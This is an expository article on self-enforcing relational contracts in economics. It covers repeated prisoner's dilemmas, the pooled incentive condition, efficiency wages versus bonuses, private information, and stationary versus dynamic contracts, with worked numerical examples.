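# Self-enforcing relational contracts and the role of credible punishment

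## Relational contracts and the repeated games behind them

A relational contract is an agreement that no court enforces. Each party keeps it because breaking it would bring a larger loss than gain, usually the loss of future dealings. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, describe such contracts as informal agreements "sustained by the value of future relationships" and find them common within and between firms. Economists have applied the idea to employment, supply chains, partnerships, sovereign debt and international agreements. The theory is a branch of contract economics that uses game theory, in particular the study of repeated games, which the same players play many times.

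### A bonus that no court can enforce

*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Malcomson, 2010) builds the basic model of the field on a buyer who wants a good-quality component from a supplier. Both can see how good the component is once it arrives, but neither can prove it in court, so they cannot write an enforceable contract that ties payment to quality. The buyer can still offer a fixed payment, which a court will enforce, and promise a voluntary bonus if the quality is good.

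Suppose a good component is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the supplier 4 to make, while a poor one is worth nothing and costs nothing. Without a relationship, each party earns an outside option of 1 per period, the buyer by making the part in-house and the supplier by serving another customer. The buyer offers a fixed payment of 2 and promises a bonus of 4. If the supplier delivers a good component and the buyer pays the bonus, the supplier nets 2 and the buyer nets 4.

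In a single deal, the buyer will not keep the promise, because paying the bonus once the component has arrived brings the buyer nothing. The supplier foresees this and spends nothing on quality. The buyer foresees that in turn and will not pay 2 for a worthless part. No other fixed price would make both willing to trade, because trading a poor component produces 0 in total, while they could earn a total of 2 by not trading. They therefore do not trade, although trade in good components would have left both better off.

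Now suppose the same two parties meet every period, and the supplier will leave for good if the buyer ever withholds the bonus. Withholding it saves the buyer 4 today, but from the next period on the buyer earns 1 instead of 4, a loss of 3 per period. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit received next period. The buyer's future losses are therefore worth 3δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least 4 when δ is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. A buyer that patient pays the bonus. The supplier would save 4 by skimping but would lose the bonus of 4 and the future business. Economists call this agreement self-enforcing because neither side gains by departing from it at any point.

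A binding commitment is a promise that an outside authority such as a court will enforce. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, adopts the American legal definition of a contract as a promise that the law backs with a remedy for breach. The usual remedy is money. Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser (2023), in *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts*, give the example of a worker who agrees to a wage before the market wage rises above it. If the worker leaves, the court awards the employer the difference between the two wages, so the worker gains nothing by leaving. This works only when the judge has evidence of the breach. A firm may catch a security guard asleep on the job, but if no third party can confirm it, the firm cannot make legally enforceable pay depend on the guard's staying awake.

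Most real agreements combine enforceable and unenforceable terms, like the fixed payment and the bonus in the example above. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, adds that at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement, since judges and officials have their own incentives; economists treat courts as an outside force to keep their models manageable.

### Two meanings of the discount factor

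δ can reflect both impatience and the chance that the relationship survives. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, one unit next year is worth 1/1.05 today, or about 0.95. If there is also a 10 per cent chance each year that the buyer's product line closes for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct, next year's gain from trade arrives only nine times in ten, and the value today of one unit falls to 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86. Both causes lower δ and the algebra treats them identically, so a very patient buyer in a fragile relationship may behave just like an impatient buyer in a stable one.

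Experimenters rely on this equivalence because they cannot keep people in a laboratory forever. Instead, they announce a fixed probability that another round will follow. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) trace this method to Roth and Murnighan's 1978 work. With a continuation probability of 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average, and players never know whether the current round is the last.

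MacLeod and Malcomson (2023), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, note that outside the laboratory δ may be low because interest rates are high, the state enforces contracts badly, or the state may seize assets. They conclude that relational contracts can achieve little where these problems are severe. Unfortunately, the economies with these problems are often the ones that most need a substitute for courts.

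### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The argument about the bonus is a special case of a more general argument, which game theorists usually explain with the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two workshops might exchange goods once a month. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to send sound goods (cooperate) or shoddy ones (defect). The table shows the payoffs to one workshop, and the same table applies to the other.

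| | The other sends sound goods | The other sends shoddy goods |
|---|---|---|
| Send sound goods | 3 | 0 |
| Send shoddy goods | 5 | 1 |

In a single exchange, each workshop earns more by sending shoddy goods, whatever the other does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore send shoddy goods and earn 1 each, though each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

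In the repeated game a strategy is a complete rule that fixes what a player does after every possible history of play. The simplest rule that supports cooperation is the trigger strategy: send sound goods in the first month, keep doing so as long as nobody has ever sent shoddy ones, and after any defection by either side send shoddy goods forever. Suppose both workshops follow it. A workshop that stays honest earns 3 every month, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A workshop that cheats earns 5 this month and 1 in every later month, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

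3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Cheating gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in every later month. At δ = 0.5, those future losses are worth 2 today, which equals the gain. At δ = 0.4 they are worth only 1.33, so both cheat. At δ = 0.6 they are worth 3, which exceeds the gain, so the arrangement holds. For any prisoner's dilemma, the critical value of δ is the one-off gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the loss per period that follows.

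This calculation covers only the months before any defection. The threat of punishment is also credible only if a workshop would carry it out. Game theorists therefore require a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply after every possible history, including histories that should never occur. The trigger strategy meets this requirement because, after a defection, each workshop expects shoddy goods from the other in every later month. Sending sound goods would earn it 0 this month instead of 1 and change nothing later, so it prefers to keep punishing. It is still doubtful that the punishment would last, because both workshops would gain by agreeing to forget the defection and start again, and subgame perfection does not rule that out.

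The workshops' cooperation depends on there being no known last month. If both knew that the twelfth exchange would be the last, they would cheat in it, because no later month would remain for punishment. Cheating in the eleventh would then bring no further punishment, since both would cheat in the twelfth anyway, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month back to the first.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

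Cooperation in every month is only one of the things that patient players can sustain. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists were passing it around in the 1950s before anyone had published it, describes how wide the range is. Take any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by some pattern of actions over time, and that gives each of them more than the 1 they would get by sending shoddy goods forever. If δ is close enough to 1, some subgame perfect equilibrium produces that pair of payoffs, or comes as near to it as one likes. (In more general games the floor is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player, and the exact conditions differ between versions of the theorem.)

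A δ above 0.5 makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The workshops could cooperate every month and earn 3 each. They could equally settle into an arrangement in which the first workshop sends shoddy goods every fourth month and the second tolerates it. The first then averages 3.5 and the second 2.25, which is still far better than 1. Both sending shoddy goods every month also remains an equilibrium at any δ, because neither workshop gains by being the only honest one.

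Repeated games can have many equilibria, and there is no settled rule for which one people will play. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote Jean Tirole's phrase for this, "an embarrassment of riches", and a complaint by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin that the theory "does not make sharp predictions". One way to sharpen the predictions is to ask how safe cooperation looks to a player who is unsure of the other. Suppose a workshop thinks the other is equally likely to follow the trigger strategy or to send shoddy goods throughout. With the same payoffs as before, following the trigger strategy is then the better bet only if δ is at least 0.6. Unlike the earlier threshold, this one depends on the payoff of 0 for being the only honest party. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, high rates of cooperation appeared only where cooperation was robust to this kind of doubt. *Equilibrium selection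 in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives a critical discount factor for players who can talk first, and it differs from both of the usual ones.

### Where the idea came from

The game theory was in place before economists saw much use for it in contracts. The evidence that they needed something like it came from a law professor. In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) began by asking when businesses use contract law at all. He interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, and nearly all of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Buyers sent order forms with their own terms on the back, sellers replied with forms carrying different terms, and usually nobody reconciled the two. One large maker of packaging checked its orders for five days in each of four years and found that between 59.5 and 75 per cent had produced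 no agreement on terms or no contract. The firm had money at risk because it could not resell packaging printed with a customer's design.

Disputes followed the same pattern. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancelling orders expected to be able to do so freely, paying at most for the seller's major expenses, although in law they also owed the seller's lost profit. Lawsuits were rare. One purchasing agent said that "one must behave decently" if one wants to stay in business. Macaulay's explanation included the hope of repeat orders, the cost of changing suppliers and gossip in the trade, but also personal friendships, pressure inside each firm and a norm of keeping one's word. The study is therefore good evidence that firms trade on a large scale without relying on the law, but weaker evidence that the threat of losing future trade is what keeps them honest. Macaulay warned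 of sampling bias, and many of the larger firms planned their important deals carefully.

Ian Macneil, another American law professor, supplied the name and a general theory. Kay's *Think before you tear up an unwritten contract* traces Macneil's concept of relational contracting to a long article of 1974 and a later book, *The New Social Contract*. Legal writers still use the term more broadly than most economists do. Gil and Zanarone point out that many legal writers include long-term contracts that courts enforce under special rules, which the economists' definition excludes.

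Economists took up the subject around 1980. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, stated the central condition that a party breaks the agreement only when its immediate gain from doing so exceeds the present value of what it expects to earn by continuing. No outsider decides whether anyone has broken the agreement or sets the damages.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied firms whose customers can judge quality only after buying. They assumed that every customer learns at once of any cheating and that the cheat loses all future sales of high-quality goods. This threat does not deter cheating if competition has driven the price down to cost, because a firm that earns nothing on future sales loses nothing when they vanish. Customers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality. The threat of ending a relationship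 deters cheating only when the relationship is worth more than the outside option, so firms will supply high quality only if the price stays far enough above the costs they could recover by leaving the market. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a profit of 1 a year forever is worth 20 today, so it deters any single act of cheating that gains less than 20.

Bull (1987), in *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts*, applied the argument to relations within the firm. An employer who cheats one worker may suffer no damage in the wider labour market, but the firm's other employees see what happened. Bull proved in a simple model that this internal reputation can be enough to support efficient trade between worker and employer. The discretionary bonus that Malcomson's buyer promises goes back to this paper.

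### What agreement and money add

In a basic repeated game, the players only choose actions. According to Fahn and colleagues, the theory of relational contracts adds an explicit agreement or accepted norm about how each party will behave, and payments between the parties that vary with performance.

Malcomson, following a 2003 paper by Jonathan Levin, treats the contract as an informal plan for the quality, fixed payment and bonus in every period. The folk theorem allows many equilibria, and discussing the plan gives the parties a way to settle on one. Discussion does not help enforce the plan, and writing down a plan that is not self-enforcing does not make it so.

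Payments can change which party has to be trusted. In the prisoner's dilemma, each workshop has to trust the other. In the component example, a bonus of 4 covers the supplier's cost, so only the buyer's promise is in doubt. If the buyer instead pays a fixed 6 in advance and promises no bonus, the buyer has no promise left to break, but the supplier is tempted to save 4 by skimping. The supplier earns just 1 more per period than its outside option, so it stays honest only if δ is at least 0.8. If the advance payment rises to 8, the supplier has 3 per period to lose, and the threshold falls to 0.57. The way the parties split the gains and time the payments thus determines which of them is tempted, and how strongly. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) modelled such contracts as perfect equilibria of a repeated game and proved that, with payments suitably arranged, only the sum of the two parties' future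 gains matters, not how they divide it.

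## When the loss of future gains is enough to keep both sides honest

The proof that only the sum matters takes a few lines of algebra. MacLeod and Malcomson first gave it in 1989 for a firm and a worker. In a 2023 retrospective, they restated it for a buyer and a supplier. In that version, the supplier can choose any level of performance, not just good or poor quality as in the component example.

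### Two conditions and their sum

The payments work as before: an enforceable fixed payment p and a voluntary bonus b. The supplier chooses performance q, which costs the supplier c(q) and is worth q to the buyer. The buyer sees q and decides whether to pay b, and either party may then end the relationship. (The parties could do without courts altogether if the buyer handed over p at the start of the period.)

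The surplus S is what the two earn together in a period, q − c(q), minus the sum of their outside options. The buyer gets B of this surplus and the supplier gets S − B. Suppose the terms stay the same every period, which leaves the parties no worse off when their circumstances never change, and any breach ends the relationship.

A buyer that withholds the bonus saves b now and loses B in every later period. Paying is worthwhile if

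b ≤ δB/(1 − δ).

A supplier that means to break the agreement may as well do nothing at all, which saves c(q). It then loses this period's bonus and its share of all later surplus, so performing is worthwhile if

c(q) ≤ b + δ(S − B)/(1 − δ).

Now add the two conditions. The bonus appears on both sides and drops out, and so does B, which leaves

c(q) ≤ δS/(1 − δ).

This is the pooled incentive condition. The left side is the reneging temptation, which is what the parties can gain immediately by breaking the agreement. The right side is the present value of everything they would jointly lose.

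The buyer's future losses count as much as the supplier's, even though only the supplier has costly work to do, because a buyer with a lot to lose can credibly promise a large bonus. That bonus gives the supplier a reason to perform even if the supplier expects little from the future.

Adding the two conditions shows that no agreement can survive unless it meets the pooled condition. Meeting that condition is also enough, provided each party does at least as well as its outside option. For any division of the surplus, the supplier's condition sets a minimum bonus and the buyer's condition sets a maximum. The minimum is no higher than the maximum exactly when the pooled condition holds. Some bonus then satisfies both parties, and they can adjust the fixed payment to get the division they want. The 1989 proof is much longer because it covers what each party would do after every possible history.

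### A worked example

Let performance q cost the supplier q²/2. If courts could enforce everything, the parties would choose q = 1, which maximises their joint payoff, q − q²/2. The work would then cost 0.5, leaving 0.5 for the two to share.

To see what they can achieve without courts, write O for the sum of their outside options, multiply the pooled condition by (1 − δ) and collect terms. It becomes

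c(q) ≤ δ(q − O).

With O = 0, this condition becomes q²/2 ≤ δq, or q ≤ 2δ. The parties can therefore reach q = 1 only if δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.4, they can sustain at most q = 0.8.

With O = 0.1, reaching q = 1 requires 0.5 ≤ 0.9δ, so δ must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. For lower values of δ, the best sustainable performance is the larger solution of q² − 2δq + 0.2δ = 0, which is about 0.68 at δ = 0.4. When δ is below 0.2, the equation has no real solution and the parties cannot trade.

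| Discount factor δ | Best performance, outside options sum to 0 | Best performance, outside options sum to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | no trade |

Better opportunities elsewhere weaken the relationship even if neither party uses them, because they reduce what a party would lose by breaching. They also change how trade fails as δ falls. Performance shrinks gradually towards nothing when outside options are zero, but drops from 0.2 straight to nothing when they are 0.1. Very modest performance produces too little above 0.1 to be worth protecting, so the parties cannot always rescue a relationship by asking less of each other. At δ = 0.4, for example, any performance below about 0.12 fails the condition too.

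The 1989 article has the right rule for the best performance, which is to maximise q − c(q) among the levels that satisfy the condition. For cases where the condition binds, the 2023 paper instead gives the q that maximises δq − c(q), which does not follow from the condition. In this example, that formula gives q = δ, so 0.4 when δ is 0.4, which is half of what the parties can sustain with outside options of zero. The formula picks out the performance that meets the condition with the most room to spare. That is useful for finding out whether any trade is possible, and it gives the cut-off of 0.2 above.

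### Using the condition on a real dispute

Economists can also use the condition to test explanations of why a relationship failed. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy its car bodies from a single supplier, Fisher Body, for ten years. The arrangement worked until about 1924, when Fisher refused to build a body plant next to a General Motors assembly plant in Flint. General Motors eventually took Fisher over. The economist Benjamin Klein argued that the investment had become too large for a self-enforcing agreement to support. Other economists dispute this account.

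Malcomson worked out from the pooled condition that a worthwhile investment makes an agreement harder to sustain only if it raises the cost of performing, makes performance harder to check or improves the supplier's outside option. A plant in Flint would probably have done none of these. By cutting transport costs and moving Fisher further from other customers, it should have made the agreement easier to sustain. The condition leaves another explanation open, however. Once the plant was built, many divisions of the surplus would have been self-enforcing, and Fisher may have doubted that General Motors would settle on one that repaid the investment.

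### How a bonus moves the burden

In the example with outside options of zero, q = 1 and δ = 0.6, the surplus is 0.5 per period. If the parties lose it forever, their combined loss is 0.75, which exceeds the temptation of 0.5. The agreement is therefore sustainable, but the right form of pay depends on who gets the surplus.

| Who gets the surplus | Supplier's future loss | Buyer's future loss | Total pay per period | Bonus within that pay |
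|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier gets all | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| Buyer gets all | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 |

If the supplier gets all the future gains, the fear of losing the contract is enough to make it perform. The buyer would lose nothing by breaking a promise to pay a bonus, so the supplier would not believe one. If the buyer gets all the future gains, the supplier has nothing to lose if the relationship ends and will work only for a bonus that covers its whole cost. The buyer will pay that bonus because it wants the relationship to last. If they share the gains equally and there is no bonus, the supplier will shirk, because shirking saves it 0.5 and loses it only 0.375 in future gains. A bonus of 0.25 is enough to make the supplier perform, and the buyer is willing to pay it.

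Severance pay does not make the agreement easier to sustain, because it leaves unchanged the sum of what each side would lose by breaking it. If a court makes the buyer pay the supplier 0.2 whenever the relationship ends, breaking the agreement costs the buyer 0.2 more and the supplier 0.2 less. The same goes for a bond that a worker posts on joining and forfeits on leaving. A penalty that fell only on the defaulter would raise the sum, but MacLeod and Malcomson assume that courts cannot tell whether a worker quit or the firm drove the worker out, so neither payment can depend on who was at fault.

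This cancelling requires a unit of money to be worth as much to the payer as to the recipient. Malcomson points out that the parties must be risk-neutral for the two conditions to combine so simply.

### Efficiency wages and bonus pay

The top and bottom rows of the table correspond to two rival accounts of how firms motivate workers. In one, the firm pays an efficiency wage, which is more than the worker could get elsewhere, and the worker performs to keep the job. In the other, the firm promises a discretionary bonus and pays it because it wants to keep the worker.

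Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, built the standard model of efficiency wages. Firms in the model cannot watch their workers all the time, and they punish shirking only by dismissal. If dismissed workers could immediately find equally good jobs, they would lose nothing and everyone would shirk. Each firm therefore tries to pay more than the others. When all of them raise wages, no firm pays more than the rest, but labour is more expensive and firms hire fewer people. The resulting unemployment deters shirking because dismissed workers can no longer count on finding another job immediately.

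The lowest wage that prevents shirking equals the unemployment benefit, plus the cost of effort, plus a premium. The premium is the cost of effort multiplied by

(job-finding rate + job-loss rate + interest rate) / detection rate.

Suppose effort costs a worker 1 per year, there is no unemployment benefit, and firms take a year on average to catch a shirker. Workers lose jobs for reasons other than shirking at a rate of 0.15 per year, and the interest rate is 0.05. If the unemployed take a year on average to find work, the premium over the cost of effort is 1.2, so the wage must be at least 2.2. Steady-state unemployment is then about 13 per cent. If the unemployed took only a month on average, unemployment would be near 1 per cent, but the wage would have to reach 13.2, and at full employment no wage would be high enough to deter shirking.

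Shapiro and Stiglitz call this unemployment involuntary because people without jobs would gladly work for the going wage or less. Firms turn them down because they would shirk at a lower wage and cannot credibly promise not to. In the model, a higher unemployment benefit raises unemployment by making job loss a weaker punishment, even if people look for work just as hard.

Shapiro and Stiglitz's conclusion that imperfect monitoring makes unemployment necessary depends on ruling out other kinds of pay. They considered having workers post bonds, but objected that many workers lack the money and that a firm could falsely accuse a worker of shirking to keep the bond. The risk of false accusation is a real difficulty, but it means only that the firm also needs something to lose. MacLeod and Malcomson dropped the restriction on pay and asked what every possible self-enforcing contract could achieve.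 Since the pooled condition requires a positive surplus, at least one party, though not necessarily the worker, must be strictly better off in the relationship than outside it.

Unemployment is therefore one of several possible market outcomes. If workers get the surplus, those without jobs envy those who have them. If firms get it, a firm with a filled job earns more than a firm with a vacancy, and vacancies stay open although filling them would be profitable. MacLeod and Malcomson call such vacancies involuntarily unfilled. Unemployment and vacancies can also coexist, because people will not enter contracts that depend on informal promises they do not expect others to keep.

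*Motivation and Markets* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 1998) examines how a social norm that favours economic efficiency would determine whether firms motivate workers with efficiency wages or bonuses. When workers outnumber jobs, efficiency requires every job to be filled. A firm that cheats its worker can then hire a replacement at once, so it has nothing to lose and cannot credibly promise a bonus. The surplus must therefore go to workers, as efficiency wages. When jobs outnumber workers, a worker who shirks can find another job at once, so dismissal is no threat. The surplus must then go to firms, which pay bonuses. In both cases the more numerous side of the market gets the surplus, which is the opposite of what ordinary supply and demand would suggest.

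The number of jobs depends in turn on what they cost to create. Where jobs are cheap to create, as in many services, firms create plenty of them, so workers are scarce and bonus pay is more efficient. Where each job needs expensive machinery, firms do better with efficiency wages. MacLeod and Malcomson point to sales workers' bonuses and to the five dollars a day that Ford once paid in its car factories. Both examples fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. Sales, for instance, are unusually easy to count, which would favour performance pay anyway.

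### If performance is hard to observe, or the supplier can withhold it

In the basic model, the buyer always sees how well the supplier performed. Malcomson also considers a buyer that checks only with probability ρ. Shirking goes undetected in the other periods, so the supplier's temptation to shirk rises from c(q) to c(q)/ρ. In the example with outside options of zero, sustaining q = 1 requires a δ of at least 2/3 if the buyer checks half the time, compared with 0.5 if it always checks.

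The problem is harder when the buyer's opinion of the work is private and the supplier cannot tell whether the buyer is reporting it honestly. Some conflict is then unavoidable even if both behave well, and a bonus and an efficiency wage no longer work equally well. MacLeod and Malcomson report that a fixed price with a penalty for failure works best when failures are rare, as with most manufactured goods, while a bonus for success is better when successes are rare, as in research. MacLeod concludes more generally that efficiency wages are usually not the most efficient relational contract.

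The model also assumes that the buyer already has the benefit of the work when it decides about the bonus. That suits employment and services, but a manufacturer can hold back finished goods and bargain over them. This reduces the temptation to cheat, since neither side can take the other's contribution without bargaining. It also weakens the punishment for a breach, since the two can still trade afterward. In the example, if they would split the value of the supplier's output outside the agreement, the supplier would produce 0.5 instead of 1. The temptation to leave the agreement and the surplus the agreement adds each period both fall from 0.5 to 0.125, so the critical δ is still 0.5. The two effects may not cancel exactly in other cases, which is why Malcomson warns against assuming that goods the supplier can withhold are easier to trade informally.

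### If the surplus is private information

The pooled condition assumes that both parties know S, but a worker may not know whether the firm plans to close the plant and move. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studied a principal (the party that pays) who alone knows whether its outside option is high or low.

The worked example shows how a buyer can gain by understating its outside option. Let δ be 0.4, let the supplier's outside option be 0, and let the buyer keep the whole surplus. A buyer whose outside option is also 0 can credibly promise a bonus of 0.32 for performance of 0.8. A buyer whose outside option is 0.1 can credibly promise only 0.23, for performance of 0.68, and earns about 0.75 in total if it is honest. If it instead poses as the first buyer, receives performance of 0.8, withholds the bonus and falls back on its outside option, it earns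 about 0.87.

A committed principal therefore cannot prove its commitment by offering a generous contract, because an uncommitted one would gain even more by making the same offer and defaulting. Halac proved that the choice of contract can never fully reveal which kind of principal the agent faces. If the principal makes the offers and the agent thinks it is unlikely to be committed, both kinds of principal offer the weak incentives that suit an uncommitted one. If the agent thinks commitment is likely enough, both offer strong incentives and the uncommitted principal eventually defaults. Effort may grow over the years as the agent becomes more confident, but a default also becomes more likely. If the agent makes the offers, a committed principal imitates an uncommitted one, pretending to have good alternatives so that it can keep more of the surplus.

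Parties thus break promises in the normal course of events in Halac's model, whereas nobody ever breaks one in MacLeod and Malcomson's. Halac's examples include First Boston and Goldman Sachs, which unexpectedly cut their discretionary year-end bonuses, and IBM, which gave up an implicit policy of no layoffs in the 1990s. When talk of a takeover unsettled Eastman Kodak's employees, the company instead replaced part of a relational contract with a binding commitment by introducing a formal plan that guaranteed severance pay.

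### Does the critical discount factor predict cooperation?

The pooled condition, like the threshold for the trigger strategy, leaves out what an honest party loses if the other cheats. In *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Blonski and Spagnolo criticize relational contract models in general for this omission. They found that cooperation is an implausible equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma for a significant range of payoffs and discount factors.

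The kind of doubt that raised the workshops' threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 also affects the buyer and supplier. The supplier may suspect that the buyer will withhold the bonus and leave, however good the work is. Performing costs c(q) either way, but the supplier is rewarded only if the buyer is honest. At best, the supplier performs if c(q) is no more than the probability that the buyer is honest times δS/(1 − δ). With q = 1 and outside options of zero, a supplier at δ = 0.5 must be certain that the buyer is honest. A supplier that sees a 50% chance of honesty needs a δ of at least 2/3.

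Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived a critical discount factor from axioms about which equilibrium players will choose. This discount factor is always higher than the standard one, and it had strong predictive power in their experiment.

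## Stationary contracts and when the same terms every period are best

The derivation of the pooled incentive condition assumed that the parties lose nothing by using a stationary contract, which keeps the same terms every period until someone breaks the agreement. Pay can still vary under such a contract. A worker may earn a bonus in March and none in April, as long as the same rule links the bonus to output in both months.

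"Stationary" has another sense when the people involved retire and others replace them. Suppose a firm employs a series of experts for three years each, and pays every one of them 50 in the first year, 60 in the second and 100 in the third. Each expert's pay changes every year, but the contract is stationary across generations because every expert gets the same schedule. In the results that follow, stationary means the same terms every period.

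### Why a later reward adds nothing

Constant terms are not an obvious choice. Firms often reward good work with a raise, a promotion or easier duties next year, all of which change the later terms. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, proved that under certain assumptions the parties gain nothing from such changes, so they can always do as well with a stationary contract. (Malcomson's later survey has the same title.)

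An example with two output levels shows why. A worker can work, at a cost of 2, or shirk at no cost. High output is worth 10 to the manager and low output nothing. Output is high with probability 0.8 if the worker works and 0.3 if the worker shirks. Both parties see the output, but the manager does not see the effort. The manager's outside option is 3 and the worker's is 1, so they would earn 4 in total apart. If the worker works, together they earn 8 − 2 = 6 on average, so the surplus S is 6 − 4 = 2. If the worker shirks, they earn only 3 on average, less than they would apart.

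Working raises the chance of high output by 0.5, so it is worth its cost of 2 only if the worker gets at least 4 more for high output than for low.

Let δ be 2/3, and suppose the manager gets the whole expected surplus of 2 per period. To reward high output, the manager could pay a bonus of 4 today or promise to raise next period's fixed pay by 6, which is worth 4 today. The worker values the two equally, and the raise is no more credible than the bonus. When the raise falls due, the manager's expected gains from that period on are worth 6, so 6 is the largest raise the manager would honour. When today's bonus falls due, those gains start one period later and are worth 4, so 4 is the largest bonus the manager would pay.

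The same replacement works for any contract in which today's output affects later pay. The parties add the present value of the later change to today's bonus and return to the usual terms next period. The worker's reward is unchanged. The manager pays more now but owes that much less later, so is no more tempted to cheat.

A fine is a better punishment for low output than a less productive future, such as a month in which the worker does nothing and earns nothing extra. The fine can hurt the worker just as much, but the manager receives the money, whereas the idle month destroys surplus. So whatever today's output was, the parties should follow the best available plan next period. Because next period looks exactly like this one, the same plan is best in both.

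What remains is to find how strong the incentives can be. The manager's condition for paying the largest bonus, b_max, is the same as the buyer's was, with B as the manager's share of the surplus:

b_max ≤ δB/(1 − δ).

The smallest bonus, b_min, may be negative, in which case the worker pays the manager. The worker must be willing to do that too:

−b_min ≤ δ(S − B)/(1 − δ).

Adding the two gives Levin's bound on the spread of bonuses:

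b_max − b_min ≤ δS/(1 − δ).

The right side is the same as in the pooled condition. The left side is a spread of payments instead of the cost of performance, because the manager has to infer effort from output. In the example, the bound is 4 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), so δ must be at least 2/3. If the manager could see effort directly, the temptation would be only the 2 that the worker saves by shirking, and a δ of 0.5 would be enough.

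At δ = 2/3 any division of the surplus is still possible, but unless the manager gets all of it, the worker must pay a fine for low output. If they share it equally, the manager pays the worker 2 for high output and the worker pays the manager 2 for low output. If the worker gets all of it, he gets no reward for high output and pays a fine of 4 for low output.

Levin found that the best contract has only two levels of pay, even when there are many possible output levels. The bound limits only the gap between the highest and lowest payments, so any payment in between wastes some of the available incentive. The worker should get the full bonus for every output that is more likely after working than after shirking, and the minimum for the rest.

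The argument needs four assumptions: both parties are risk-neutral, money can flow in either direction, the situation is the same every period, and both parties see the outcomes. Most of these belong to the standard framework that Watson describes, in which choosing what a party will get from next period onwards is like choosing a payment today, after discounting.

### When one party has no money to pay

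Under limited liability, payments can run in one direction only. In the example, if the manager gets the whole surplus at δ = 2/3, the worker's average pay should be 3, which covers the cost of working and the outside option of 1. The bonus alone averages 3.2, so fixed pay would have to be −0.2, meaning the worker would have to pay to come to work. Limited liability rules this out, so the worker gets 1.2 per period and the manager's share of the surplus falls to 1.8. The manager will then pay a bonus of at most 3.6, which is too little. With constant terms, the agreement therefore needs a δ of about 0.69.

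Changing the terms over time can help here. In *Dynamic Relational Contracts under Complete Information*, Thomas and Worrall (2014) describe a model by Fong and Li in which a firm that takes most of the surplus puts new workers on something like probation. The wage starts at the lowest possible level, and the threat of dismissal motivates the workers. At some point the firm drops the threat and raises the wage.

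The reason for delaying pay is clearest when only one party can commit to the agreement. Suppose an investor funds a project whose manager could run off with the proceeds. If the manager has little to gain from staying, the investor has to keep the investment small. Suppose the investor then moves some of the manager's pay from early years to later ones, keeping its present value the same. Neither party loses, because both are risk-neutral. As the large payments come closer, the manager has more to lose by running off, so the investor can safely put in more.

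A manager with money could buy the larger future share on the first day with a lump-sum payment to the investor, so the delay would be unnecessary and the terms could be constant from then on. For a manager who cannot pay that sum, the nearest substitute is to work for little or nothing in the early years.

Thomas and Worrall (2010), in *Dynamic relational contracts with credit constraints*, extended this reasoning to two partners who both invest, can both seize some of the output, and cannot borrow. Delaying pay is less obviously useful here, since the partner who pays later may be tempted to default. They proved that delay still applies, but to at most one partner. If one partner strictly prefers to continue but invests too little, the other must have received nothing in any earlier period. Otherwise the two could have delayed more of that other partner's pay and used it to support a larger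 investment.

Once a partner's early pay has reached zero, the only way to postpone more of that partner's payoff is to have the partner work more. The partner then invests more than the efficient amount, and the other partner takes the extra output. This is surprising because people normally invest too little when they fear that a partner will seize the proceeds. Overinvestment does not occur when only one partner invests.

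In the paper's numerical example, δ is 1/3 and the efficient investments are 1/3 for partner 1 and 1 for partner 2. A partner who defaults takes everything the other has produced but loses its own output. If partner 1 starts with a poor deal, worth less than 2/27 per period on average, it receives nothing in the first period and invests more than 1/3. In the second period it invests exactly 1/3. From the third period on, the terms never change, and the partners invest about 0.15 and 0.44. Both amounts are below the efficient levels because, at this δ, larger investments would tempt a partner to default. The joint payoff is then about 1.19 per period, compared with 1.33 if courts could enforce everything.

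Thomas and Worrall proved that the best contract becomes stationary after a finite time, and that this stationary phase has the largest surplus any self-enforcing contract can produce. In Ray's earlier model, where only one party is tempted to default, the terms instead move in that party's favour until it has the best self-enforcing deal it can get.

Saving does not remove the need for delay either. Thomas and Worrall found that it makes no difference to what the partners can achieve, as long as the interest rate is no higher than the rate at which the partners discount the future. During the delay, only the partner who is not waiting for pay has any income to save. That partner could hand over the savings later, when the other needs a reason to stay, but dividing earlier output differently would achieve at least as much.

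### When the worker is risk-averse and can save

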